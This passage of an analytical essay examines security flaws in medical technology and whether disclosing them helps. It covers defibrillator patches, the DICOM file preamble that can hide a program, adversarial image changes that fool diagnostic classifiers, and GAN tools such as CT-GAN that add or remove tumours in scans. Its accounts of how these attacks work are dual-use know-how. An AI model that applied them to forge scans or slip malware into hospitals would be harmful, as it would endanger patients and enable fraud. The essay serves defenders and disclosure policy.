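Having only one of the two updates turned out to be dangerous, and in one case the defence against hacking harmed a patient when no hacker was involved. Qian and colleagues described a woman whose defibrillator shocked her twice without any preceding symptoms. Her transmitter had the new patch, but the implant still had its old firmware. After the two had connected and disconnected several times, the implant treated this as a possible cyberattack and went into a backup mode, in which it gave a shock for any heart rate above 146 beats per minute. Her irregular heartbeat sometimes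 went above 150, which probably triggered the shocks. Almost three quarters of the affected Abbott defibrillators had the same combination of new patch and old firmware.

St. Jude released its first patch within five months of the Muddy Waters report and the pacemaker firmware within about a year, far faster than anything that followed the 2008 study. Publicity and a threat to the share price probably helped, as Shapiro and Siegel's argument about owners who bear only part of the harm would suggest. But the FDA was also much more active by 2016, so the short-seller's report doesn't fully explain the faster response. The pressure also fell on only one company. FDAnews' *Cardiac Devices Pose Cybersecurity Challenges, Study Finds* reported that the security firm WhiteScope examined pacemaker systems from the four biggest manufacturers and found thousands of outdated software components in every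 one.

### A medical scan that is also a program

In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the DICOM format itself, along with working code. A DICOM file stored on a disc or drive begins with a 128-byte preamble. The standard leaves the preamble's content open so that one file can work with two kinds of software. In digital pathology, for example, an image of a microscope slide can be valid both as DICOM and as TIFF, a common image format.

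Computers often recognise a file's type from its first few bytes. In a DICOM file, these belong to the preamble, which can contain anything, so a file can be both a valid scan and a valid program. A radiologist who opens it in a viewer sees an ordinary image, but if someone runs it as a program, it does whatever its author intended. The image doesn't have to change, so the file doesn't mislead a radiologist or a diagnostic AI. It could, however, help an attacker take over a computer that handles scans.

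Markel Picado Ortiz of the security firm Cylera demonstrated this for Windows in April 2019. He published a technical paper and his code, both of which are linked in NIST's *CVE-2019-11687*, the official record of the flaw. According to CISA's *DICOM Standard in Medical Devices*, the report came out without coordination with the agency or any known manufacturer. CISA began notifying manufacturers only after the code was public.

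The code was less useful to an attacker than it may seem, because opening the scan in a viewer doesn't start the program. DICOM (2019), the body responsible for the standard, explained that an attacker would have to trick someone into running the file or already have another way to run it. So the technique helps mainly with hiding malicious software and carrying it into a hospital. It may do this well, since hospital antivirus software often skips medical images, according to the official description of the flaw reprinted in SystemTek's *DICOM Part 10 File Format Vulnerability* (2019). SecurityWeek reported Cylera's warning that even if the software finds the program, the usual clean-up procedures could delete or leak the patient's data.

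A skilled attacker might well have found the technique without Picado Ortiz. The DICOM standard is free to download and describes the preamble, and programmers had long known how to make files valid in two formats. His code probably helped people who could adapt a program but wouldn't have studied the standard. Manufacturers could have read the standard too, but there is little sign that they checked preambles before he published, so they probably learned more from him than the best attackers did.

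### Why the preamble is still there

The standards body answered on 6 May 2019, about three weeks after the disclosure. It defended the preamble as a useful feature, and advised hospitals to scan DICOM files for viruses and to prevent their import systems from running files on discs. It also noted that machines don't send the preamble when they exchange scans over the network using the DICOM protocol. This gives protection along much of a scan's usual route through a hospital, but not when a patient brings a disc from another clinic.

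The preamble remained in the standard. DICOM's *Media Storage and File Format for Media Interchange* (2024) warns of the danger and lists precautions a product might take, such as looking for executable content or cleaning the preamble. It doesn't require any of them, on the grounds that the right response depends on what the product is for. Manufacturers only have to state in their documentation what their product does about the danger. A hospital whose staff know to look for this can therefore compare products before it buys.

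A flaw in a standard is harder to remove than a flaw in one product because many companies have built on the standard, and some of their products rely on the flawed feature. Removing the DICOM preamble would break files that use it to work in two formats, and it wouldn't change the scans already in archives or the software already in hospitals.

Hospitals are still better placed here than they are with digital signatures, because an import station can inspect preambles even if no one else does. In April 2025, *ELFDICOM*, a blog post by Ryan Hennessee of the security firm Praetorian, recommended accepting only preambles that are empty or match a known harmless format, and blocking those that begin like a program.

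Hennessee's post also extended the attack to Linux, which medical devices also use, and explained how to build such a file. He wrote that the flaw could be made less dangerous but not fixed. The post showed defenders that checking only for Windows programs was not enough, but it also gave attackers a worked example for a second system. Attackers probably gained only modestly, because Praetorian was reusing Picado Ortiz's idea and someone still had to run the file. Hennessee declined to develop the attack further because he thought that would only improve what the hidden program could do.

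### Why no attack on a patient is on record

Halperin and colleagues knew of no patient harmed by a malicious attack on an implant. Eighteen years later, Menon found that the FDA had received no reports of injuries or deaths from any of the weaknesses described in its communications. When the St. Jude pacemaker firmware came out, the FDA and Abbott said there were no reports of anyone using the flaws to hack a pacemaker, according to IT Pro. Neither CISA's alert on the DICOM flaw nor Praetorian's post six years later mentions anyone using such a file against a hospital.

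Fixes made after disclosure can explain only a small part of the lack of reported attacks on these devices. People who favour publication might argue that disclosure led to protection before attackers could act, and their best evidence is the St. Jude transmitter patch, which reached nearly every active unit within a few years at most. Most of the other fixes came late or reached few people. About three quarters of eligible Abbott devices still had old firmware more than four years after the pacemaker update, and Medtronic took eight years after Radcliffe's demonstration to recall its pumps. Anyone eager to attack these devices therefore had plenty of time and many targets.

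Attackers have little motive to target most patients' implants. Hacking a stranger's pacemaker earns no money, and a would-be murderer has simpler methods. A few patients are exceptions. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* recounts that former US Vice President Dick Cheney had his heart device modified out of concern that someone could send it a fatal command.

Criminals attack hospitals regularly, so lack of motive can't explain the DICOM case. They seem to have had easier ways in. Forescout found that Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group, had abused Philips software for viewing DICOM images to install a backdoor on victims' computers. The group was willing to exploit medical imaging and didn't need the flaw in the file format.

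Withholding details does not seem to explain the lack of recorded attacks either. Halperin and colleagues held back what an attacker would need and Picado Ortiz published his code, yet neither disclosure led to a recorded attack on a patient. The two attacks are too different for this to be a proper test, but the comparison suggests that access and motive mattered more than instructions.

Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed, because a doctor who sees an implant fail will usually suspect a fault. In the case that Qian and colleagues described, the defibrillator's backup mode had recorded no heart trace during the shocks, which left less evidence. Official reporting was also slow. In July 2011 a researcher who worked on *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* reported a software weakness in a defibrillator to the FDA as a test, and the report took nine months to appear in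 the agency's database. The lack of known attacks is good evidence that attacks on implants have been uncommon, but much weaker evidence that none have happened.

If hardly anyone wanted to attack these devices, publication did little harm, but the fixes can't have prevented many attacks either. Their value is mostly in protecting patients from possible future attackers. Researchers who study diagnostic AI, including Samuel Finlayson and colleagues, have compared their field with pacemakers. But a forged scan can support an insurance claim, which gives fraudsters a financial motive they don't have for hacking a stranger's pacemaker.

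## Small image changes that mislead diagnostic classifiers

If an insurer lets software decide whether a scan justifies treatment, a fraudster only has to fool the software, not a radiologist. An adversarial example can do this with changes to the image that are too small for a person to notice. Computer scientists had published the basic method for ordinary photographs by 2014, so the medical papers that followed revealed little new technique. They showed that the method works on diagnostic models and explained who might profit from using it.

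### How the attack is computed

The attacker tries to raise the model's loss, a number that is high when the model confidently gives a wrong answer and that developers bring down during training. With scan $x$, correct label $y$, model $f$, change $\delta$ and limit $\epsilon$, as before, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\bigl(f(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\leq\epsilon$$

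where $L$ is the loss and $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the change, often the largest change to any single pixel. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the most common way of solving it. The attacker calculates for every pixel whether making it slightly brighter or slightly darker would raise the loss, moves all the pixels a little in the harmful direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats.

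Small changes to an image can mislead a classifier when their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a very simple model multiplies the brightness of each of a million pixels by a weight of plus or minus 0.0001, adds up the results, and reports cancer if the total exceeds 50. A healthy scan scores 20. An attacker changes every pixel by one step on a 256-step brightness scale, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the score, but together they add 100, so the model reports cancer. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.1. Real networks are far more complicated, but according to *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018), researchers generally think that adversarial examples arise from the parts of a network that add things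 up in this simple way.

An attacker with full access to the model can do this calculation on it directly, while one without access has to do it on a substitute model and rely on the result transferring to the real one. Some attackers could also send the real model many test images and learn from its answers, but the two medical studies that follow do not cover this.

### Three diagnostic models in 2018

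Finlayson and colleagues built three classifiers, modelled on well-known medical AI systems, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. They tested both invisible changes and visible patches, which an attacker computes once and can paste onto any image. For comparison, they pasted in patches made from ordinary medical images. The table gives the share of images that each classifier classified correctly.

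| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible changes, full access | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible changes, no access | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, full access | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Computed patch, no access | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

When the attacker had full access to the models, the invisible changes made every answer wrong, and the models' average confidence was 100 percent. Ordinary patches lowered accuracy much less than computed patches did, so the computed patches weren't working just by covering part of the image.

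The researchers put their code online. They had trained the classifiers on public images and made the invisible changes with an existing public software library, so a competent programmer could have done the same work without them, and the code mostly saved time. It may have helped more with the patches, which take some skill to compute, but the method for making them had also been public since 2017.

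### What an attacker without access has to guess

Experiments in which the attacker has no access to the target model probably make the attack look easier than it would be against a real hospital, where the attacker may know neither the model's design nor its training data. Finlayson and colleagues gave the substitute model the same design as its target. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) report in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* that every earlier medical study of this kind had also trained both models on the same data.

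Bortsova and colleagues tested how much such guesses matter, using retina photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes. They focused especially on pre-training. Developers of medical AI often start with a network that has already learned to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and then train it further on medical images. This can save time and improve accuracy, but it also gives models from different developers something in common.

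They measured performance by AUC. A model scores 1 if it ranks every diseased image above every healthy one, 0.5 if it does no better than chance, and 0 if it ranks every healthy image above every diseased one. The table shows the target's AUC before and after the attack.

| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, both pre-trained | 0.94 → 0.00 | 0.78 → 0.31 | 0.87 → 0.61 |
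| Same design, neither pre-trained | 0.86 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.48 | 0.87 → 0.41 |
| Different designs, both pre-trained | 0.94 → 0.24 | 0.78 → 0.50 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Different designs, neither pre-trained | 0.86 → 0.55 | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.87 → 0.71 |

Shared pre-training made the attack much more effective on retina and chest images, even when the two models had different designs, but less effective on lymph node images. Pre-training had improved the retina models a lot, the chest models a little and the lymph node models not at all, so it may help attacks transfer between models only where the networks keep using what they learned from ImageNet. This explanation is plausible but rests on three datasets.

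The training data mattered too. When both models had the same design and neither was pre-trained, training the substitute on different retina photographs from the same collection weakened the attack, leaving the target with an AUC of 0.56 instead of 0.44. Halving the number of the attacker's photographs as well left it at 0.75. Keeping training images private may still not protect a hospital with a small collection, because its model may need public pre-training to be useful, and that pre-training also makes it easy to attack. A retina model trained from scratch on a small collection had an AUC of only 0.61, too low to be of much use. Pre-training raised this to 0.88, but the attack then reduced it to 0.13.

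Openness about ordinary, harmless models can therefore help attackers as well. Bortsova and colleagues advised developers of clinical systems to keep the network design, pre-training and details of the training data private, and to consider using fewer standard parts. They wanted the methods for evaluating performance to stay public, and recommended secrecy only alongside other defences.

This advice has a drawback, because a hospital needs to know which patients a model learned from to judge whether it will work on the hospital's own patients. Developers could give the details privately to regulators and customers, but details shared with many customers may leak. Bortsova and colleagues published all their own code and trained models, which is consistent with their advice because it covers only systems meant for clinical use. However, an attacker could try those models as substitutes for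 any clinical system built from the same public parts.

In most of their tests without access, the changes became visible before the attack reached its full effect. They concluded that medical systems may not be very easy to attack under these conditions.

### From images to insurance claims

Finlayson and colleagues thought fraud was the most likely motive for such attacks. They cited an estimate that medical fraud in the United States cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, and described a Florida dermatologist who went to prison for 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. To prevent this, an insurer might require a classifier to confirm each melanoma before paying for surgery. A dishonest dermatologist could submit photographs of another patient's melanoma, but medical images can be as distinctive as fingerprints, so the insurer might detect the switch by comparing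 them with earlier ones. An adversarial change to the patient's own photograph would avoid this problem because the image would still match the patient. If the dermatologist altered only borderline cases, even an expert reviewer would struggle to prove that anything was wrong.

Readers of the preprint objected that the danger was unrealistic. Finlayson replied in his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019). He agreed that attacks on imaging systems were not very realistic yet, because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image-reading software to approve anything. The attacks also required someone willing to submit a manipulated image but not a completely false one. He thought many doctors would be more comfortable rotating an image or choosing the most favourable of several.

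He wrote that most machine learning in the health care industry was processing insurance claims. He and his colleagues therefore shifted their attention from images to billing in a follow-up article in *Science*, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019). They had found no sophisticated attacks in health care, but many cruder practices with the same aim. Some providers bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed. Others submit codes that can all be true but are chosen to get a particular answer from the insurer. For example, the Endocrine Society advised doctors not to use the billing code for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse to pay, and to list the conditions that make up the syndrome instead. The article predicted that billing departments would use better tools to choose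 codes as insurers used better software to detect the practice.

Finlayson was less worried about people hacking diagnostic software to injure patients. In his FAQ he compared this with pacemaker hacks, which had been around for more than a decade, though few people seemed motivated to carry them out. He also thought adversarial attacks were far from the biggest problem with medical AI, and was more concerned about, for example, models that fail on new groups of patients.

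He published anyway because he thought the people investing heavily in AI at hospitals and insurers generally didn't know that adversarial examples existed. If he was right, this is good evidence that defenders knew less than potential attackers could easily find out, although it comes from his own conversations, not a survey. An article in *Science* was a sensible way to reach these people. Fraudsters probably learned something from it too, since it explained where the money was and said that modern software could fairly easily turn the image attack into a commercial product.

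Finlayson and colleagues were undecided about how soon to act. They borrowed the "procrastination principle" from the early internet, whose designers left many problems for users to solve later instead of building solutions into the network. Acting early could make medical AI more resilient, but it could also commit hospitals to clumsy rules against the wrong threats. They opposed keeping vulnerable models out of use until they were robust, because that could take a long time and patients would lose the benefits meanwhile.

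They did suggest one short-term step. A scanner or camera could compute a fingerprint of each image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and store it securely. An investigator could later check whether the classifier had received the same image. Unlike building a more robust classifier, this doesn't require solving the underlying machine learning problem. It can't detect manipulation before or during capture, though, and the 2018 preprint had already noted that an attacker could put a patch on the camera itself. Hospitals would also need equipment that supports the check, which could take many years, judging by the slow spread of digital signatures.

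### What radiologists notice in altered mammograms

Invisible changes have a weakness when a radiologist also reads the scan, because the software reports a tumour and the radiologist sees none. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested an attack without this weakness. Their attack was a form of image tampering that added cancerous tissue to mammograms or removed it. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network makes fake images while another learns to tell them from real ones.

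The study drew on 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women. Zhou and colleagues trained a diagnostic AI on most of the mammograms and tested it on images it hadn't seen. The AI classified 363 test images correctly, but gave the opposite diagnosis for 251 of them (69.1 percent) after they were altered. It changed its diagnosis for 42 of the 44 images altered to remove signs of cancer and 209 of the 319 altered to add them.

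If the GAN removed every sign of cancer from an image, a perfect reader would also call that image healthy. Training the AI to resist invisible changes would not help, because it would be reading the altered image correctly. The AI was also fairly weak, recognising only 44 of the 74 cancerous images in the test before anyone altered them.

Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and judged whether each was real. They identified between 29 and 71 percent of the fakes, and experience didn't seem to predict how well they did. After studying 100 pairs of real and altered images, they took a second test with new mammograms. Two of them got clearly better at spotting fakes, going from 51 to 65 percent and from 35 to 51 percent. The first of these two also accepted fewer genuine images as real, down from 65 to 49 percent. The least experienced reader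 got worse at spotting fakes, falling from 44 to 27 percent.

Radiologists at work might notice fewer fakes than the readers in the study did, since nobody tells them that half the images are false. But they can usually look at earlier mammograms and the patient's history, which those readers didn't have. The study also used images at reduced resolution, and the readers didn't have to make a diagnosis. We therefore can't infer from it how many patients would get the wrong treatment, but it does show that hospitals can't rely on radiologists to catch good forgeries by eye.

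Zhou and colleagues described their networks and training in detail but kept the mammograms private to protect patients. Other researchers can request them under a data agreement. Withholding the images probably slows down an attacker who has no mammograms, but Zhou's team pointed out that someone could train such a GAN on images from elsewhere.

Bortsova and colleagues considered invisible changes the more likely threat, because they always look realistic and don't require the attacker to train an image generator, which is difficult. Zhou and colleagues considered tampering harder to detect. Both could be right. Invisible changes are enough if software decides alone, but an attacker who also has to fool a radiologist needs to visibly change the image.

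### Defences that failed

Adversarial training makes a model harder to attack but usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images, according to *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025). If accuracy fell from 95 to 93 percent, software that reads 50,000 X-rays a year would make 1,000 more mistakes annually. Those extra mistakes are hard to justify when nobody has recorded such an attack in clinical use. Adversarial training could be worthwhile for an insurer's fraud check, where an attacker has more to gain and a mistake may be easier to correct.

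Other defences leave the model unchanged and try to detect adversarial examples, or remove the adversarial changes, before the images reach the model. These defences may reduce accuracy less, but they give no guarantee against changes they fail to detect or remove. Their inventors have also often tested them too weakly. A defence may stop every existing attack and still fail against an adaptive attack, which is one designed specifically to get around that defence.

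Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen defences they examined from leading machine-learning conferences, although the inventors of nearly all of them had already tested them against some kind of adaptive attack. One detector looked for two properties of adversarial examples, at least one of which was supposed to be likely to show. The researchers found images that showed neither, and reduced the protected model's accuracy to zero on a standard set of small photographs without the detector catching any of them. With a better-chosen measure of the attack's success, they also reduced another defence's accuracy under attack from 55 to 37 percent in one version and from 30 to 11 percent in the other. They had expected this defence to survive because its inventors seemed to have done everything right.

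The attacks required no new technical tools. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the inventors' tests had failed because of poor method, so they walked readers through each attack from the first guess to the final result. Descriptions of finished attacks usually omit this practical knowledge, which could teach an attacker as well as a defender. The inventors also learned specific things from it. For example, one defence's code left out a standard step, and the defence would probably have worked better with it.

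Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues told the inventors of all thirteen defences and offered them the adversarial examples. Twelve groups replied and confirmed the results. The researchers then released the code for all their attacks. They argued that this followed the computer security community's practice of warning those affected first, and said they knew of no system in use that relied on these defences. They admitted that someone might use their methods to break a real system, but firmly believed that the benefit to people designing defences significantly outweighed this risk. They didn't measure the benefit or the risk. Still, their case is fairly strong, because attackers already had the tools and the results apparently exposed no system in use.

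Better testing has not produced a reliable defence. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defences that adaptive attacks have bypassed. It also says that public leaderboards, which test every model in the same way, have made evaluations more reliable. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes even resistance to small, bounded image changes as "largely unsolved" and says that many evaluations still lack rigour. Researchers still propose new defences for medical images, such as the detector in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Given this record, a hospital should not rely on a new detector until outsiders have attacked it.

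*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) measures how well models cope with naturally occurring image corruption and presents this as a more realistic test. This focus fits Finlayson's view that hospitals have more to fear from ordinary failures than from attackers. However, a model that copes with accidental noise may still fail on noise designed to mislead it.

Breaking defences may soon take much less expertise. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that people had to design adaptive attacks by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break published image defences on their own, and describes this as hard but not out of reach for the models of the time. AI tools have since become very good at finding flaws in ordinary software. A supplier therefore shouldn't assume that its detector is safe just because few people know how to attack it.

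### Publishing without a reliable fix

The main argument that publishing another attack helps defenders, even if no defence works reliably, is that it stops hospitals and insurers from trusting defences that fail. If they can't repair a model, they can still change how they use it, for example by keeping a person involved in the decision.

Suppose an insurer buys a detector that supposedly catches 90 percent of altered images, and stops checking images by hand. Fraudsters submit 100 altered images a year. The insurer expects 10 to get through, but the fraudsters have learned to evade the detector completely, so all 100 do. Then a researcher publishes the detector's failure, and the insurer brings back human checks, which catch 30 percent of the altered images. Only 70 now get through, even though nobody has repaired the detector. In this invented case, publication reduces successful fraud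 unless it raises the number of attempts to 143 or more a year. If most of the altered images are borderline cases and human checks catch only 5 percent of them, publication becomes harmful at 106 attempts.

On these numbers, publishing would look worse if the fraudsters hadn't already known how to evade the detector. In that case, the researcher should warn the insurer and the supplier first, so that the human checks are back before the details come out. The delay would be useful even without a technical fix.

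This reply justifies breaking defences that people use or might soon buy. It is a weaker justification for another paper showing that an unprotected classifier is vulnerable. The first medical demonstrations alerted hospitals and insurers to a vulnerability that many of them didn't know about, but a similar attack on one more type of scan now adds little for attackers or defenders. A study such as Bortsova and colleagues' is more useful to defenders because it identifies choices that make a system easier or harder to attack.

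The warning also has to reach the people who buy medical AI. Tramèr and colleagues told the inventors of the defences and published for other researchers, but hospital purchasing staff are unlikely to read research papers. Regulators could close this gap by requiring suppliers to test their products against adaptive attacks. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and mentions adversarial examples, but doesn't specify how to test for them. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed tests can make a certificate of robustness worthless and leave users exposed. A supplier that chooses its own test could meet the requirement with a weak one, and its compliance would give hospitals a reason to trust a defence that doesn't work.

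## CT-GAN: adding and removing tumours in CT scans

Even a diagnostic model that passed every robustness test would give a wrong answer if the scan showed a tumour the patient didn't have. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) described software that automatically adds lung tumours to chest CTs or removes real ones. They tested the forgeries on radiologists, showed in a real hospital that an attacker could reach the scans, and published their code.

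### How the software changes a scan

CT-GAN uses in-painting, a technique photo editors use to fill a hole in a picture with something plausible. The software cuts out a small block of the scan where a tumour should appear or disappear, and blanks the middle of the block. A neural network fills the gap based on the surrounding tissue, so a new nodule can join up with the lung wall or an airway as a real one would. The software then blends the block back into the scan.

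The network learns by competing with a second network, as in the GAN that Zhou and colleagues used on mammograms. Mirsky and colleagues trained two pairs of networks. One pair learned only from blocks with large nodules, so it fills every gap with a nodule. The other learned from blocks with only tiny, harmless nodules, so it fills the gap with healthy-looking tissue.

CT-GAN alters only a small block of the scan, because a full lung CT can contain more than 150 million points, far more than GANs could handle at the time. Nearly all of the scan remains genuine, so it still matches the patient's earlier ones.

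Most of what the attack needed was already public. The in-painting method came from earlier work on ordinary pictures, and the 888 training scans came from a free research collection. Other researchers had published more than 100 papers on GANs in medical imaging since 2016, mostly for harmless purposes such as producing extra training images. In one, two radiologists couldn't reliably tell small generated pictures of lung nodules from real ones. Mirsky and colleagues' new step was to put a nodule into a complete scan of a real patient so that it fitted the surrounding anatomy.

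### How often the forgeries deceived radiologists

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, first diagnosed 80 chest CTs without knowing that any had been altered. The researchers had added tumours to 30 of the scans, removed every nodule from another 30, and left 20 alone. The radiologists then learned about the attack and looked for tampering in 20 more scans, of which five had tumours added, five had tumours removed and ten were unaltered. A lung cancer screening AI that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017 also analysed the scans.

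In the first trial, the radiologists made one wrong diagnosis in 60 readings of genuine scans, but they were nearly always wrong on the altered ones. For the second trial, the paper gives two sets of success rates for the attack and doesn't explain the difference. The introduction gives 60 percent for added tumours and 87 percent for removed ones, while the results section gives 70 and 90 percent.

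The most likely explanation is that the introduction counts only the radiologists, while the results section adds the AI as a fourth reader, which the attack deceived every time. The table shows whole numbers of readings that fit the published percentages. These counts are a reconstruction, but adding the AI accounts for all four differences.

| Trial and change | Introduction | Fits three radiologists | Results section | Fits radiologists plus AI |
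|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, tumour added | 99% | 89 of 90 | 99.2% | 119 of 120 |
| No warning, tumour removed | 94% | 85 of 90 | 95.8% | 115 of 120 |
| Warning, tumour added | 60% | 9 of 15 | 70% | 14 of 20 |
| Warning, tumour removed | 87% | 13 of 15 | 90% | 18 of 20 |

If this is right, the introduction's figures better reflect how the radiologists did. Mirsky and colleagues also write that the attack deceived the AI every time, but their detailed table for the first trial shows that the AI still found cancer in 4 of the 30 scans with tumours removed. In the same table, the radiologists missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings of these scans, which is 90 percent, not 94. In all the sources, the AI accepted every added tumour.

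The second trial had only fifteen readings of the same five scans, too few to measure precisely how much a warning helps with added tumours. It probably helps somewhat, since one radiologist noticed a pattern that revealed several of them. It seems to help less with removed tumours, where the radiologist has nothing suspicious to look at. The warned radiologists also mistook some real findings for fakes and had little confidence in their answers, so Mirsky and colleagues suspected that radiologists would often not report tampering even if they noticed something odd.

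Deceiving a radiologist doesn't always lead to the wrong treatment. The three radiologists wanted follow-up for all the patients with added tumours, and an immediate biopsy or surgery for about a third of them. Christian Dameff, an emergency doctor and security researcher, said in Kim Zetter's Washington Post article *Hospital viruses* (2019) that doctors take several more steps before operating or starting chemotherapy. He added that the patient would still suffer distress and might have trouble with insurance. Removing a tumour may be more dangerous, because a patient whose scan looks healthy may never have the biopsy that would reveal the mistake.

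### Whether a simpler forgery would have worked

Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether an attacker needed a neural network. They used software to paste pre-cut images of real tumours into ten healthy scans, then mixed these with ten scans of patients who had cancer. One radiologist, who knew some scans were fake, identified all ten fakes but also judged three of the genuine scans to be fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways, and their grain didn't match the surrounding tissue.

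By comparison, warned radiologists accepted CT-GAN's added tumours in about 9 of 15 readings. The comparison is rough because it relies on a single radiologist, who had also noticed the pattern in CT-GAN's tumours and may have been unusually observant. Nobody tested pasted tumours on radiologists who hadn't been warned, or tested forgeries made by hand by a skilled artist. Still, the result suggests that in 2019 CT-GAN gave attackers a new ability to make convincing forgeries automatically.

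### What the researchers released

Mirsky and colleagues made almost all of their work public. They presented the paper at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference that makes its papers and recordings available for free. They also put their source code and tampered scans online, along with a video of the hospital test. The paper doesn't mention releasing trained networks, but each one took only 26 hours to train on a single graphics card. Someone with experience in machine learning could therefore have used the code to build a working forgery tool without much trouble.

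Some information from the hospital test went to only a few people. With the hospital's permission, the researchers intercepted a scan of a medical dummy on its network. They found that the images travelled unencrypted, even over a connection that was supposed to encrypt them. They reported the weaknesses to the hospital's IT staff and the company that supplied its PACS, who could repair the network, and the paper names neither the hospital nor the company. They published the forgery method, which no single company could fix, for anyone to read.

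In an article on the legal news site JD Supra, Mirsky defended the decision to publish details of the attack. He said he wasn't worried about giving anyone ideas, because deepfakes had been well known since 2017 and malicious people had surely thought of altering scans already, and some might have done it. According to Zetter, the researchers also wanted to draw attention to security weaknesses in imaging equipment and networks. She quoted a hospital security engineer, an FDA official and Dameff, and none of them objected to the release.

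Mirsky's argument is convincing about the idea of altering scans, but it doesn't cover the code. His experiment with pasted tumours suggests that an attacker who had only the idea would have struggled to make a good forgery. The code helped most in the case Mirsky considered simplest, insurance fraud, where a patient can usually get a copy of their own scan without breaking into a hospital. A patient or accomplice who could run the code but couldn't have invented the method was in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

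The advantage attackers gained was probably temporary. By 2024, researchers including Mirsky had adapted Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to add and remove tumours. Without CT-GAN, someone would probably still have found a way to do this with a general-purpose generator by about then. If so, the release gave attackers a head start of at most about five years. Mirsky had predicted that tampering would become more evident within two to four years, but in 2023 Kelly and colleagues still knew of no such attack outside research. A successful forgery might, however, go unnoticed.

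### What defence researchers did with the scans

Researchers need tampered scans to test a detector, and the release supplied them, including to some people with few resources. Solaiyappan and Wen (2021) compared eight types of software on CT-GAN's scans in *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection*. Solaiyappan was at a high school in California at the time. Their neural networks recognised added tumours with 95 to 99 percent accuracy and removed tumours with 93 to 98 percent.

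Those figures are weak evidence of how a detector would do in a hospital. Solaiyappan and Wen had only 106 tampered images, which they multiplied by flipping, shifting and rotating them. For added tumours, they also gave the software only the area around the suspicious spot. They tested it only on forgeries from CT-GAN, so it may have learned to recognise traces specific to that program rather than tampering in general.

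Finding the altered spot in a whole scan is much harder. According to *GAN-based Medical Image Small Region Forgery Detection via a Two-Stage Cascade Framework* (2022), each CT-GAN forgery changes at most about one in 256 of the pixels in a slice. Most earlier detectors were designed to detect images generated entirely or almost entirely by a GAN, and could easily miss such a small change.

In *M3Dsynth*, Zingarini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) tested whether detectors could recognise unfamiliar forgeries. They trained CT-GAN's network from scratch, built two other generators, and used all three to make 8,577 altered lung scans. A detector trained on ordinary computer-generated pictures did no better than guessing on these scans, even when the researchers showed it the altered area. After they retrained it on forgeries from one of the three generators, it recognised those from the other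 two with 92 to 98 percent accuracy.

They then tested several detectors on whole scans, setting each one to raise a false alarm on 1 percent of genuine scans. The best, TruFor, caught at least 89 percent of the altered scans for every combination of the generator it had trained on and the generator that had altered the scans. A weaker detector caught only 38 percent in one combination. This is good evidence that a detector can learn signs that different generators have in common, although all three generators changed the same kind of nodule in scans from the same collection.

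Mirsky, one of CT-GAN's creators, also co-wrote *Back-in-Time Diffusion* (Grabovski, Yasur and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a detector that can be trained without labelled forgeries. The team tested it on tumours made by CT-GAN and on newer ones made with Stable Diffusion.

In *CTForensics*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) reused both sets of scans in a harder test. They trained seven detectors on synthetic CT images from one generator and tested them on images from ten. Half the test images were genuine, so random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time.

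| Detector | CT-GAN tumours | Stable Diffusion tumours | Average over ten generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.3% |
| UFD | 50.0% | 49.9% | 70.4% |
| SAFE | 54.1% | 59.5% | 64.1% |
| NPR | 73.1% | 78.4% | 73.2% |
| FerretNet | 76.9% | 97.0% | 78.9% |
| FreqNet | 98.5% | 97.9% | 86.5% |
| Li and colleagues' own | 89.8% | 91.1% | 96.0% |

Seven years after CT-GAN appeared, three of these detectors still did barely better than guessing on its tumours. Li and colleagues' detector had the best average but was less accurate on altered tumours than on most wholly synthetic scans. FreqNet was best at finding altered tumours but close to guessing on scans from two of the other generators. *MedForge* (2026) likewise reports that existing detectors did much worse on unfamiliar forgeries, while its own detector stayed above 89 percent accuracy on four collections of medical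 fakes.

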